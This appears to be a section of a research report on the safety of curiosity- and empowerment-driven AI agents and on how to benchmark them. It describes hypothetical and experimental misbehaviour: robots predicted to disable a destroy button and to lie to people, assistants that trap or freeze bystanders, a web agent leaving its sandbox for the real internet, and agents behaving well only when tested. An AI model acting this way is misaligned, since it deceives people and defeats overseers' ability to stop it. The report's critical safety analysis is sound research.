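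When io9 asked whether a superintelligence of this kind would be friendly, he replied that there was no universal answer yet. He pointed to trading programs that compete with one another and have become largely indifferent to the human economy, but said cooperation should emerge if it opens up more future possibilities than competition does. On this view, an agent cooperates only as long as cooperation gives it more options, so two disks helping each other is no evidence of how a disk would treat another that stood in its way.

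His four simulations only weakly support a prediction about all AIs. But for an agent that maximises its own options, the prediction follows from the definition, provided that the agent's model includes the world outside the box and its horizon is long enough to reach it.

### Would a curious AI favour humanity?

The best-known argument that curiosity makes AI safer comes from Elon Musk, who founded xAI in 2023. According to Fortune (2023), he called a "maximally curious, maximally truthful" AI "probably the safest approach", because a superintelligence would find a world with humans much more interesting than one without them. He said that all the planets, moons and asteroids in the solar system are probably less interesting than humanity.

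To conclude that we would be safe, we have to accept that developers can make an AI curious above all else, and that it would find humans more interesting than anything it could replace them with. We also have to accept that it would preserve whatever interests it, and that being preserved this way would be good for us.

A recent version appears in 虎嗅网's *马斯克最新访谈* (2026), a Chinese translation of Musk's October 2026 interview with his biographer Walter Isaacson. Musk argues that a curious AI would value human civilisation as a sample of evolution. He also says that humans can't expect to remain in control, and compares us to chimpanzees in a nature reserve, whom people observe from a distance. The comparison makes the last premise easier to accept only by lowering the standard, since chimpanzees in a reserve survive but have no say in where its borders are.

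The writer Scott Alexander criticised the argument in Astral Codex Ten's *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023). He noted that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, but "this rarely ends well for the ...". A curious AI might make half of humanity suffer as a control group. It might dissect a few thousand people and then simulate the rest using few resources, or lose interest once it had learned enough about humans.

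These are thought experiments, so they don't show how likely such outcomes are, but the formulas for curiosity don't rule them out. An agent that seeks information gain would lose interest in people as it learned to predict them, just as it would in the cupboard that always holds the same object. An agent that seeks prediction error would stay interested in anything random, so it might prefer a television showing random noise to people. Alexander suspected that most formal definitions of curiosity have a dull "superstimulus" like this, and the experiments with noise support his suspicion for prediction error.

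Musk compares humanity with Mars, but a powerful AI could also compare us with everything it might build from the same materials. It might also learn more by interfering with us than by leaving us alone. In the alarm experiment of Viteri and colleagues, the agent that sought information gain permanently turned off a working display to inspect a machine. Its drive gave the display no value beyond what the agent could learn from it.

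Alexander also doubts that developers could create a maximally curious AI. If they reward it for acts that look curious, it might acquire any of several goals that produce those acts. This is less of a problem for the agents in this report, because their programmers write the drive as a formula. But the programmers still have to choose the formula, and none of the curiosity formulas includes a term for people's welfare.

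Alexander's final point is that mistakes are harder to correct in an AI built to put curiosity first. If an AI follows orders, its developers can order it to be curious and later order it to stop, but an AI that puts curiosity first has no reason to obey the order to stop. Alexander likes the idea of an AI that tries to understand the universe, but thinks this can't be the whole safety plan.

### Exploration that cannot be undone

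Curiosity can also do harm by accident. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2021), Michael Cohen, Elliot Catt and Marcus Hutter proved that an agent will eventually be destroyed or incapacitated with probability 1 if its performance is certain to approach the best possible in every environment that a computer could simulate. Roughly, a destroyed agent can no longer earn reward, and an incapacitated agent's choices no longer make a difference.

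To see why, suppose there is a button the agent has never pressed. In one possible environment consistent with everything the agent has seen, the button leads to the maximum reward. To do well in that environment, the agent must eventually press the button, so it will press it even if the real button destroys it. The proof assumes that the real environment never lets the agent get close to the maximum reward, because an agent already that close could stop exploring without missing much.

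The risk of death grows quickly with the number of experiments, even when each one is fairly safe. If one experiment in 1,000 is fatal, an agent has a 37 per cent chance of surviving 1,000 experiments and less than a 1 per cent chance of surviving 5,000.

The theorem is about harm to an agent with a task reward, so it applies to curious agents and their neighbours only by analogy. The neighbours may be worse off than the agent. An agent that expects its own death to end its rewards has a reason to protect its own life, but if an experiment poisons a river, the agent survives and has learned something. The careful behaviour in the demonstrations may also have required many fatal mistakes. Curious agents learned to avoid dying in video games because the game restarted after each death, which isn't possible after poisoning a real river.

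The theorem does not cover agents that stop exploring or that settle for less than optimal performance. Cohen, Catt and Hutter designed an agent called Mentee, which aims only to do as well as a human or other mentor. Mentee uses information gain to decide when to ask for help instead of what to try, and is more likely to hand control to the mentor when exploration looks informative. This makes exploration safe, but only if the mentor knows which experiments are dangerous.

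### Empowering a person instead of the robot

In a December 2026 interview with Tablet magazine, translated in another *马斯克最新访谈* from 虎嗅网 (2026), Musk spoke favourably of a different goal, which he recalled from an AI safety conference in Puerto Rico. An AI would maximise the freedom of action of humanity as a whole, as long as nobody used that freedom to harm others. This goal is much closer to empowerment than to curiosity, and the AI would maximise our options rather than its own.

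*Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) develops a proposal of this kind for robots. Isaac Asimov's fictional three laws require robots to protect humans, obey them and preserve themselves, in that order of priority. Robots can't easily interpret words such as "harm", so Salge and Polani replaced each law with a quantity that a robot could calculate.

| What the robot increases | Whose actions count | Whose sensors count | Asimov's law |
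|---|---|---|---|
| Human empowerment | The human's | The human's | First: protect humans |
| Human-to-robot transfer empowerment | The human's | The robot's | Second: obey humans |
| Robot empowerment | The robot's | The robot's | Third: protect yourself |

Salge and Polani start from the premise that injury, imprisonment and obstruction all reduce what a person can do. A robot that keeps a person's empowerment high should therefore avoid causing such harm and try to prevent it. A robot that responds reliably to a person's actions gives that person a way to direct it, and one that preserves itself can go on helping. Salge and Polani offer this as a set of guidelines for a robot to follow alongside its main job, not as a complete account of ethical behaviour.

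In one simulation, a laser kept a person from passing but could not hurt the robot. Human empowerment was highest when the robot stood in the beam and let the person through. This was true only when the person was close enough to cross the beam, so the robot would have had no reason to block the laser with no one nearby.

Another simulation shows why it matters whose empowerment a robot maximises. The robot shut down automatically whenever it came too close to a person. This reduced its own empowerment to zero, so a robot that maximised only its own empowerment would keep away. Transfer empowerment was higher in a ring around the person at the shutdown distance, where the person could stop the robot by stepping forward. Salge and Polani explain that control over something shared is a limited resource, so the robot can't decide where it goes if the human does.

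We therefore can't use the good behaviour of agents that empower themselves as evidence about agents that empower people, or the reverse. In the same room, the two drives had opposite effects on whether the agent stayed close to the off switch.

Salge and Polani also discuss a companion character in a dungeon game that avoided standing in the player's line of fire because it predicted that the player might shoot it. The designers reduced this problem by making the companion assume that the player would never kill it. The same assumption could stop a robot from avoiding its off switch, but only while the robot wrongly believes that nobody will use the switch, and it might learn otherwise from experience.

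The companion in one version of the game maximised a weighted mixture of the three quantities. When enemies threatened both characters, it saved itself first, let the player take minor damage, and then killed the enemies. Salge and Polani defend this order because a player may gain more from a surviving companion than from avoiding minor damage. Mixing the quantities makes it more reasonable to assume that a helpful robot will stay in working order and within reach, but somebody has to set the weights. If human empowerment always came first, the other two quantities would almost never affect the companion's choices, because some tiny improvement in human empowerment would nearly always be available.

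They suggest that a robot with a long enough horizon might need only human empowerment, since it would foresee that it must survive and respond to help later. They did not test this.

The first premise also overlooks that people sometimes give up options on purpose, as in Marcus and Davis's example of marriage. A robot that maximised their empowerment would have a reason to interfere. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* recommends that AI systems learn human values statistically, which could help a robot distinguish people who give up options willingly from people who are forced to. But the advocates of empowerment hope to avoid having to learn what each person wants.

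### How helping one person can harm another

A robot that empowers its user may disempower somebody else. Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, using simulated worlds of five by five cells. Each world contained a user, a bystander, an assistant, walls and boxes. The user and the bystander walked towards goals that moved whenever they were reached. The assistant learned to help the user by moving boxes, and its reward did not include the bystander's empowerment.

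The researchers computed empowerment three steps ahead and added it up over an episode, with less weight on later steps. They then measured

disempowerment = bystander's empowerment with a random assistant − bystander's empowerment with the trained assistant

A positive result means that the bystander had less control with the trained assistant. The researchers also trained assistants that inferred the user's goal and helped the user achieve it. The table shows how often the bystander lost control in 100 random layouts for each set of abilities.

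| What the assistant could do | Assistant maximises user's empowerment | Assistant infers user's goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push neighbouring boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push and pull neighbouring boxes | 56% | 61% |
| Move any box | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander for three steps | 27% | 96% |

The paper's headline range of 27 to 96 per cent combines both kinds of assistant. The range for empowerment alone is 27 to 56 per cent, and the 96 per cent figure comes from assistants that infer goals. When the assistant could move any box, empowerment was clearly less harmful than goal inference.

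Yang and colleagues watched the assistants in the worst layouts to see what went wrong. One that could only push boxes stood on the bystander's goal for the rest of the episode. Another built a narrow passage out of boxes and stood in it. A third left the bystander trapped in a corner because the user never needed to go there. Assistants that could freeze the bystander did so when the bystander tried to move near the user.

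An assistant that does nothing for the trapped bystander can count as disempowering, because the comparison is with a random assistant that sometimes moves the right box by luck. Some people would call this a failure to help rather than harm. The definition also counts any loss above zero. If the researchers set no minimum, an assistant with no systematic effect on the bystander would score about 50 per cent from measurement noise alone. The percentages are therefore less informative than the size of the losses and the examples of blocking and freezing.

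Yang and colleagues also prove when such losses must occur. Suppose the trained assistant takes 10 more actions, after discounting, that help the user but hurt the bystander than the random assistant does. If the bystander loses at least 0.2 bits each time, the total loss is at least 2 bits, and the bystander ends up worse off unless other actions bring gains of 2 bits or more. The theorem requires only that the assistant's objective leave the bystander out, so it applies even without any hostility towards the bystander.

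The obvious fix is to count the bystander's empowerment as well as the user's. In a further test with 110 layouts, the researchers trained an assistant to maximise the sum of the two. An assistant trained to maximise only the user's empowerment had harmed the bystander in 106 of these layouts, a much higher rate than in the main experiment, so the two tests are not directly comparable. The new objective raised the bystander's empowerment in 52 per cent of those 106 layouts and made no significant difference in the rest, but the user reached fewer goals.

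### Whose power counts

Adding up everyone's empowerment does not settle how to share it. Suppose a user and a bystander can each choose between two chairs, which gives each of them one bit of empowerment. A robot also decides who controls a lamp's two bulbs. Each bulb can be red or blue, so it adds one bit for whoever controls it. The total is four bits whether one person controls both bulbs or each controls one.

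| Who controls the lamp | Robot's gain | User | Bystander | Sum for the two people | Fair total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot | 2 bits | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| User | 0 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| One bulb each | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |

A robot that maximises its own empowerment keeps control of the bulbs, while one that maximises the user's empowerment gives the user control of both. A robot that maximises the sum of the two empowerments has no reason to share control equally.

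The last column uses the formula from *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, published in August 2026. The paper first measures each person's power by the goals that the person could reach. In the version it recommends,

power of one person = log₂ of the sum, over possible goals, of (chance of reaching the goal)²

where the chance is lower for goals that take longer. Somebody who can certainly reach either of two goals has 1 bit. Somebody with a 50 per cent chance of reaching each of four goals has 0 bits, because squaring favours reliable control. The paper then combines people's power in a way that gives extra weight to those who have little:

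fair total = −log₂ of the sum, over people, of 2^(−ξ × power)

ξ sets how strongly the formula penalizes inequality, and the table uses ξ = 1. If everyone starts with one bit, this value means that no gain to one other person can outweigh somebody losing their last choice. With ξ = 3, no gain to seven other people can outweigh that loss. Protecting one person against any gain to the other 8 billion would require a ξ of about 33. How far the formula repairs the premise about bystanders therefore depends on the ξ its designers choose.

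The paper predicts that its robot would respect social norms, make binding promises and ask people to confirm orders. For example, if a person gives the wrong order 10 per cent of the time and is slightly impatient, the robot would ask for one confirmation. A robot that maximised the older measure of human empowerment would not ask, because that measure ignores human error.

These are mathematical results and informal arguments about simplified situations, not observations of a working system. They assume that the robot has a good model of the world and of how people behave. The paper calls for independent experts to look for failures, and it describes some behaviour that many people would not accept. Suppose two neighbours would each help to repair a shared road, but only if the other did. The robot might falsely tell each that the other had already agreed, because the lie would help both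 of them by getting the road repaired. It might also gain more power than the people it serves, for instance by making discoveries that only it can understand.

The paper predicts that the robot would usually let people pause it but would disable a button that destroys it. It would protect itself because people could achieve less without its help and destruction would make that loss permanent, even though its own survival is not part of its objective. Basing the objective on human empowerment instead of the robot's own therefore removes one reason to resist shutdown but introduces another.

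This prediction depends on why the robot thinks people press the button. In the paper's model, people press it with a fixed probability whenever they can, as if by accident. Real people might destroy a robot because it was malfunctioning. A robot that understood this would see some value in the button, but a robot with a faulty model of the world might not realise that it was malfunctioning.

### Softer choices and shorter horizons

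The fair objective includes a safeguard against errors in its measure of power. The robot chooses actions at random, with probabilities proportional to 2^(β × score), instead of always taking the one with the highest score. If one action scores 3 bits higher than the only alternative and β = 1, the robot is 8 times as likely to choose it. With β = 3, it is 512 times as likely. A robot with a low β relies less on the formula capturing everything that matters, because it doesn't always maximise the score. But it also more often chooses actions that really are worse, and random choices can be dangerous near a cliff or an operating table.

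Designers can also limit how far ahead an agent looks. An agent with a horizon of five steps has no reason to disable an off switch that nobody will use for another hundred steps. At least while the horizon stays short, the premise that an agent seeking options for itself won't plan to escape or seize control holds again.

A short horizon also makes a protective robot less useful. Salge and Polani point out that such a robot might stop a bullet or a fall, but would not understand why people restrict their own freedom now to prevent environmental damage later. It couldn't foresee a slow poisoning, so it couldn't act to prevent one and might even cause one. A robot with a short horizon can also cause immediate harm. The assistants that blocked bystanders calculated empowerment only three steps ahead, but on a five by five grid that was far enough for them to find a way to stand on a bystander's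 goal.

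## What a convincing benchmark would measure

A benchmark has to test each of the six premises that connect a demonstration to a conclusion about safety separately, because any one of them can fail on its own. A single overall score could not distinguish an agent that builds shelters because of its drive from one that builds them because the game offers little else to do.

| Premise | Test | Result that would count against it |
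|---|---|---|
| The behaviour occurs regularly | Predict it in writing, then train many agents from new seeds | It appears in fewer agents or worlds than predicted |
| The drive causes it | Train controls on a survival reward, a random reward and a shuffled drive | A control agent does it as often |
| It survives a new state description | Compute the same drive over several sets of variables | It appears with only one set |
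| It survives changed conditions | Add noise, alter the horizon, and use worlds that somebody else chose | It disappears outside the original settings |
| The label fits | Show clips to judges who do not know which agent they are watching | The label leads judges to wrong predictions |
| Sensible behaviour is safe | Add people and an off switch, and search for the worst behaviour | The agent harms somebody or resists being stopped |

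### Predictions, controls and judges

Researchers should write down their prediction before training any agents, and deposit it where they can't change it. The prediction should define the behaviour precisely enough for a program to detect it, and specify when in training they will look for it. Timing matters for the Crafter houses because Ji and colleagues report that agents learn to build them "early in training". A researcher who can choose among 20 saved versions of each agent may find house-building in agents that later stopped doing it.

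Someone other than the agent's designers should choose the test worlds. ARC-AGI-3, a 2026 benchmark of puzzle games without instructions, shows how to do this. According to *Schema* (2026), it has 25 public games and 110 that the organisers withhold. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) treats two games as probably too similar if one program can solve both and is at least 50 per cent shorter than two separate solutions placed end to end. Players that act at random also get up to a million steps on each game, and must not beat any level after the introductory one. A benchmark for drives could use this last test to reject worlds in which an agent can "build a shelter" by acting at random.

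A control agent with a survival reward shows what an agent does just to stay alive. One with a random reward, such as an arbitrary formula applied to its inventory, shows whether any consistent incentive would produce the behaviour. For a shuffled drive, researchers record the rewards that a real empowerment agent received and give them to a new agent in random order, so that no action earns more than another. They should also subtract the average from each reward, because a positive average would reward the agent for staying alive.

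Blinded judges can test both labels and resemblance to people. In Sam Devlin and colleagues' 2021 Navigation Turing Test, people watched pairs of video game clips and chose the one that looked more like a human player. Stephanie Milani and colleagues reported in 2023 that judges could not reliably distinguish their agent from a person. Milani's team had designed the agent to move like a person, so its success does not show that human-like movement arises from a drive.

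Such a test is too easy to pass if the study is small. If judges pick the human in 12 of 20 pairs, the result is consistent with guessing, but their true accuracy could be as high as 78 per cent. If the judges were really guessing, researchers would need about 155 independent judgements to have an 80 per cent chance of showing that accuracy is below 60 per cent.

Judges should watch clips of the intrinsically motivated agent and the control agents in random order, without titles. They should describe what they see before anyone suggests a word such as "play", and then predict what the agent will do in a changed scene. For example, a judge who calls a structure a shelter should predict that the agent will build less once the enemies are harmless.

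Finally, researchers should spend as much effort looking for the worst behaviour as for the best. If an agent does serious harm in one world in 10,000, a test on 128 random worlds has only a 1.3 per cent chance of including such a world. A search program can find such worlds more reliably by repeatedly altering a world to make the agent behave worse. For example, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues trained an opponent to exploit KataGo, a program that plays Go better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 per cent of its games by luring KataGo into blunders, a weakness that ordinary matches against strong players had not exposed.

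### How many agents and how many worlds

Suppose all five agents trained from five seeds build a shelter. If the true success rate is p, the chance of five successes is p⁵. This equals 5 per cent when p is 0.55, so the result supports only a rate above about 55 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. The same calculation tells us how much harm a clean record still allows. If an agent does nothing harmful in n worlds, the highest plausible rate of harm is

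1 − 0.05^(1/n), or roughly 3/n when n is large

| Number of trials | Lowest plausible success rate if all succeed | Highest plausible harm rate if none does harm |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 55% | 45% |
| 13 | 79% | 21% |
| 40 | 93% | 7.2% |
| 128 | 97.7% | 2.3% |
| 2,995 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

An agent with a clean record in 128 worlds could therefore still do harm in 2.3 per cent of similar worlds. To show that the rate is below one in a million, we would need about three million worlds without an incident.

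The table assumes independent trials, but repeated tests of one trained agent are not independent evidence about a drive. Suppose half of all seeds produce agents that always build and half produce agents that never do. One agent tested in 128 worlds will build in all of them or in none, and we would learn almost nothing about whether an agent trained from another seed would build.

If researchers train k agents and test each in m worlds, the number of independent trials that their data are worth is roughly

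k × m / [1 + (m − 1) × ρ]

where ρ measures how alike one agent's results are across worlds, from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical. Ji and colleagues tested five Crafter agents in 128 worlds each, or 640 episodes. If ρ were 0.5, those episodes would be worth about 10 independent trials. Forty agents tested in 16 worlds each would also give 640 episodes, but they would be worth about 75. Lidayan and colleagues came closer to this by training 13 agents of each type.

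Differences between seeds can be large enough to mislead experts. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters* (2017), Peter Henderson and colleagues trained ten agents with the same algorithm and settings but different random seeds, then split them into two groups of five. The groups' average results differed so much that they seemed to come from different algorithms.

### What existing benchmarks can show

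The house-building agents trained in Craftax-Classic, the fast version of Crafter, which counts 22 achievements but doesn't count shelters or measure safety. Michael Matthews and colleagues reported in 2024 that an agent trained on the game's own reward earned about 90 per cent of the maximum after a billion steps, which took less than an hour on one graphics processor. The game is therefore no longer a hard test of competence, but its speed makes it good for training agents with many different random seeds.

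The Unsupervised RL Benchmark, which Michael Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures whether a drive prepares an agent for later tasks. Simulated robots explore for up to two million steps without a task, then practise one of 12 tasks for 100,000 steps. Sai Rajeswar and colleagues later reached about 94 per cent of expert performance on the version that uses camera images. The score depends only on the later task, so it doesn't measure how the robot behaved while following its drive, which is what we want to know.

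Agents in *BuilderBench* (Ghugare, Creus Castanyer et al., 2025) don't decide what to build, though the benchmark sounds closer to the shelter claim. Each agent controls a robot arm and experiments with blocks until it builds a given target structure. One of the 51 targets is a T, made of two blocks side by side on top of a third. The centre of each upper block lies exactly above an edge of the lower one, so the T topples easily. Turning the lower block by 45 degrees extends its support to 0.71 block widths from the middle, which is enough to hold both upper blocks.

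Ghugare and colleagues tested three language models from early 2026, which newer models have since replaced. The models solved most of the easy tasks but almost none of the 27 hard ones. On the T task, an agent based on Claude Opus 4.6 tried to place the same block three times without turning the lower one, and later concluded that the structure was impossible. To save money, the researchers ran each combination of model and method only once per task. A single failure is compatible with a success rate of up to 95 per cent on that task, but failures across so many hard tasks make a high average rate very unlikely.

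BuilderBench tests whether an agent can discover how to build a target structure, which is useful for studying exploration. It can't show that building comes naturally to an agent, because it gives the agent the goal of building. Researchers can use the simulator without a target, as Ji and colleagues did with their gripper and three blocks, but they then lose the benchmark's measure of success.

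In ARC-AGI-3, players see a grid of coloured cells and have to discover both the rules and the goal. The score compares the number of actions an agent takes with the number taken by people who were also new to the game. If people need h actions for a level and the agent needs a larger number a, it receives (h/a)² of the credit. *Transforming Integer Grids to Spatial Intuition* (2026) points out that an agent which takes twice as many actions as people receives a quarter of the credit, while thinking between actions does not lower the score. An agent that takes three times as many actions as people because it plays with each new object would receive 11 per cent. The benchmark therefore rewards exploration that quickly leads to the hidden goal and penalises exploration for its own sake.

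The best systems scored below 1 per cent on ARC-AGI-3 when it launched in March 2026. By September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 99.9 per cent and used fewer actions than the median person on 96 per cent of levels. Needing fewer actions than people is impressive, but it does not make an agent more like a person.

The software around a model, called a harness, made a large difference to scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a harness that preserved its reasoning between moves, but at most 62.7 per cent with the standard one, which carried forward only the notes it saved. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) had described a similar effect with an earlier model. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the gap persisted in December, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent with the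 first kind of harness and 70.3 per cent with the standard one. A comparison of two drives can't show which is better if one agent also has a better memory, so all the software except the drive has to stay the same.

A high score is also weak evidence for any particular drive. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system that scored 75.56 on the public leaderboard without a learned exploration policy. In that system, a language model tested its guesses about the rules in short bursts of actions and kept notes in files.

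Two older benchmarks measure safety more directly. *AI Safety Gridworlds* (2017), by Jan Leike and colleagues, contains eight small environments that each isolate one problem. Each has a reward that the agent sees and a hidden score that measures whether it behaved as its designers wanted. In one, the agent may be stopped on its way to a goal, but it can detour to press a button that disables the interruption. Researchers could replace the visible reward with empowerment and count how often the agent presses the button. In 2024, Roland Pihlakas and Joel Pyykkö extended the approach to problems such as sharing resources with other agents. However, both benchmarks test only hazards that their designers already knew about.

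SafeLife, which Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley released in 2019, measures side effects in a world based on Conway's Game of Life. It compares the living patterns after an agent has acted with those that would have developed if the agent had done nothing. This comparison would have detected that the flying agent dug out the middle of its world. But SafeLife can't distinguish welcome changes from unwelcome ones unless its designers label them, and it doesn't test whether an agent resists being switched off.

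### Estimating the power of language-model agents

A benchmark could also directly measure how much power an agent has. *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* (Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) proposes doing this with effective empowerment, which it defines as the information an agent's present action carries about its later situation.

The program converts written descriptions of a situation into lists of numbers, so that different wordings of the same situation get similar lists. It then learns to score how well the present situation predicts a later one, with and without information about the agent's action. The average difference between the two scores estimates how much that information improves the prediction.

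The program's estimates were fairly accurate in two small games where the researchers could calculate the true values, a grid with boxes and the Tower of Hanoi puzzle. Rank correlations between the estimates and the true values ranged from 0.80 to 0.94. The program also handled changes in wording better than a simpler method that counted every new sentence as a new situation. In the reworded grid game, its typical error was 0.05 bits, compared with 0.30 for the simpler method.

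Song and colleagues then applied the program to agents using copies of real websites. Empowerment correlated with task performance at 0.83 to 0.94 on three of the four sites, but not on a shopping site where the hard part was reasoning about prices. Across all the sites, the correlation was only 0.39. One model had high empowerment on a copy of Reddit partly because in 40 per cent of its runs it left for the real internet, where it saw many new pages and failed its tasks. In a customer-service test, weak models scored higher on empowerment than strong ones because their invalid commands produced many different error messages.

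These cases show that the estimate does not always track competence. Whether it measures power is a separate question, and the definition itself gives a reason for doubt. An action can't carry more information than there is variety in the agent's choice of actions:

effective empowerment ≤ H(action | present situation)

Suppose an agent has taken over a server and can run eight commands with different results. If it is equally likely to run each one, its effective empowerment is 3 bits. If it always runs the command that deletes everything, its effective empowerment is zero, even though its access is the same and its potential empowerment is still 3 bits. An agent that gathers power but doesn't use it, or uses it single-mindedly, could therefore have a reassuringly low effective empowerment score.

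Much of the variety in the experiments came from the tasks. The researchers gave the agents many different goals, which led them to act differently in similar situations, but the program had no access to the goals. An agent's score therefore depends partly on the mix of tasks evaluators choose. The measure also leaves out influence over what other people or agents believe and decide, as Song and colleagues acknowledge.

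One proposal is to use sudden rises in empowerment to flag important actions. In one test, an agent had to find a username and password on a hidden page before it could administer a shop, and GPT-4o with a short memory succeeded in 137 of 182 runs. The average empowerment estimate was 0.27 bits for entering valid login details and −0.09 bits for entering invalid ones. Empowerment can't be negative, so the estimate for invalid details was off by at least 0.09 bits. More importantly, the agent needed to log in to do its assigned work. A monitor based on this measure might detect that an agent has gained access, but somebody would still have to decide whether the agent was entitled to that access.

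For now, the estimate is better for finding moments to investigate than for certifying that an agent has little power. To validate it as a measure of power, researchers could give agents known sets of permissions and vary how predictably the agents act. The score should change with the permissions, but the inequality implies that it will also change with the predictability.

### A protocol for the claim that empowerment makes agents build shelters

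To test this claim, we first need a definition of a shelter that a program can apply. We could say that an agent has built one if, for at least 30 consecutive steps of its first night, no enemy could walk to a cell beside the agent, but one could if we removed the blocks the agent had placed. The second condition excludes agents that hide in natural caves. An agent that dies before nightfall counts as not having built a shelter.

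We call an agent a builder if it makes a shelter in at least 64 of 128 unseen worlds. The written prediction would be that most empowerment agents are builders at the end of training, and that builders are more common among them than in any of four control groups:

- agents with a novelty drive computed from the same 12 inventory numbers
- agents with a survival reward
- agents with a random reward based on those 12 numbers
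- agents with a shuffled drive whose average reward is zero

All groups would use the same network, training time and number of simulated steps. A program would count the shelters, and blinded judges would check a random sample of its decisions.

To choose a sample size, suppose that 80 per cent of empowerment agents and 40 per cent of agents in each control group are builders. With five agents per group, Fisher's exact test at the 5 per cent level would detect this large difference only about 14 per cent of the time. With 40 per group, it would do so about 95 per cent of the time, and the chance of the empowerment group beating all four controls, as the prediction requires, would be at least 79 per cent. Because the group must win every comparison, testing it against more controls does not raise the chance of a false success.

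The five groups need 200 agents in total. Training all of them for two billion steps each would take about 400 hours on one graphics processor at the speed Matthews and colleagues reported. The empowerment agents would take longer, since they also train a classifier and try out skills from copied states, but a university laboratory could probably run the experiment.

The next step is to train further groups of 40 empowerment agents under changed conditions.

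| Change | Expected if empowerment leads agents to seek protection | Result that would weaken the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Enemies cannot hurt the agent | Much less building | Agents build just as often |
| The game replaces each item the agent places | Building continues | Building stops, so it was a side effect of changing the inventory |
| The drive uses the nearby map or the agent's position instead of its inventory | Building continues | Only the inventory produces shelters |
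| The horizon is 10 or 100 steps instead of about 20 | Building continues at the longer horizon, at least | Building occurs only at 20 steps |
| One action in five fails at random | Building continues, with more mistakes | Building disappears |
| Another team designs the maps and enemies | Building continues | Building occurs only on the original kind of map |

The claim would fail if fewer than 26 of the 40 agents in the main group were builders. If only half of all such agents were builders, a group of 40 would include 26 or more about 4 per cent of the time, so a lower count would not show that most are builders. The claim would also fail if any control group built shelters about as often, because we could then explain the shelters without empowerment.

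Some results would narrow the claim instead of refuting it. If agents built shelters only when we computed empowerment over their inventory, we could still say that this form of empowerment makes agents build shelters in Crafter, but we could not predict from this what an empowerment agent with a camera would do in a forest.

A final group of tests would cover safety. We could add a switch that stops the agent and a villager who owns a pile of wood and has to cross the agent's building site to reach food. The program would count thefts, blocked paths and attempts to wall off the switch, while a search program looked for the layouts that produced the most of them. Even if none of the 40 agents did any of these things, up to 7.2 per cent of agents trained the same way might still do them.

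### What a safety case would add

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Marie Buhl and colleagues recommended safety cases for advanced AI in *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024), drawing on industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The shelter protocol could contribute evidence, but whoever writes the safety case would also have to state where the agent will work, what harm it could do there, how much risk is acceptable and who can stop it.

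In *Safety Cases*, Joshua Clymer and colleagues (2024) distinguish several arguments a developer might make for a system's safety, including that the system is unable to cause a catastrophe, that outside controls would prevent one, and that the system would behave well even though it could cause one. For an agent confined to Crafter, the first argument is easy to make and does not depend on the agent's drive. People who infer safety from sensible behaviour are making the third argument, which is the hardest to support with tests because it concerns what the agent would do if it could cause a catastrophe.

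The second argument doesn't depend on a benign drive. *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (Korbak et al., 2025) describes a test in which a red team makes an AI agent try to steal data, and the developer measures whether the safeguards stop it. For an empowerment agent, we could reward escape directly and see whether the barriers hold. If they did, that would be more reassuring than a video of the ordinary agent building a house, provided that the red team is at least as good at escaping as the ordinary agent.

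A safety case also needs evidence that its tests measure what they are named for. Andrew Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 language-model benchmarks in *Measuring what Matters* (2025) and found that only 16 per cent used statistical tests to compare models. In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues found that scores on many safety benchmarks rise with general ability, so a more capable model can appear safer without its aims changing. A benchmark for intrinsically motivated agents could have the same problem. If agents that collect more achievements also block the villager less, they may just be better at walking round people. Researchers should compare agents of similar ability and include situations where greater skill makes harm easier.

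Critics can object that no finite set of tests covers an agent more capable than those tested. For any 128 worlds, we can imagine two agents that behave identically in all of them and differently in the next. A more capable agent can also reach situations that earlier agents never did. An agent that can't make a pickaxe will never tunnel under a villager's house, so its clean record isn't evidence that a more capable agent wouldn't. The statistical limits above don't answer this objection, because they hold only if future worlds resemble the test worlds and the agent stays the same.

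A capable agent might also recognise when it is being tested. Joe Needham and colleagues reported in 2025 that leading language models could often distinguish evaluations from ordinary use, although less well than people could. A simple curiosity or empowerment agent has no reason to behave well for an examiner, but if its world model included examiners who switch off badly behaved agents, behaving well during tests would preserve its future options.

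The objection is correct about any claim that a drive is safe in general, but testing is still useful. Engineers also test bridges and aircraft a finite number of times, and they can extend the results because they understand the forces involved and limit the loads. Some conclusions about agents also extend beyond the test worlds because they follow from the definition of the drive. For example, we don't have to test every possible off switch to know that a path-entropy agent loses all its future reward if it is permanently shut down. However, the conclusions we can currently derive this way are more often warnings than guarantees.

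Developers can also limit the testing needed by approving an agent only for a stated environment, horizon and level of ability, and testing again when any of these changes. They should test a series of agents, because they may see danger in the trend before a limit is reached. Suppose agents with horizons of 5, 10, 20 and 40 steps harm the villager in 0, 0, 1 and 4 per cent of worlds. These results would be a good reason not to approve an untested agent with a horizon of 80 steps.
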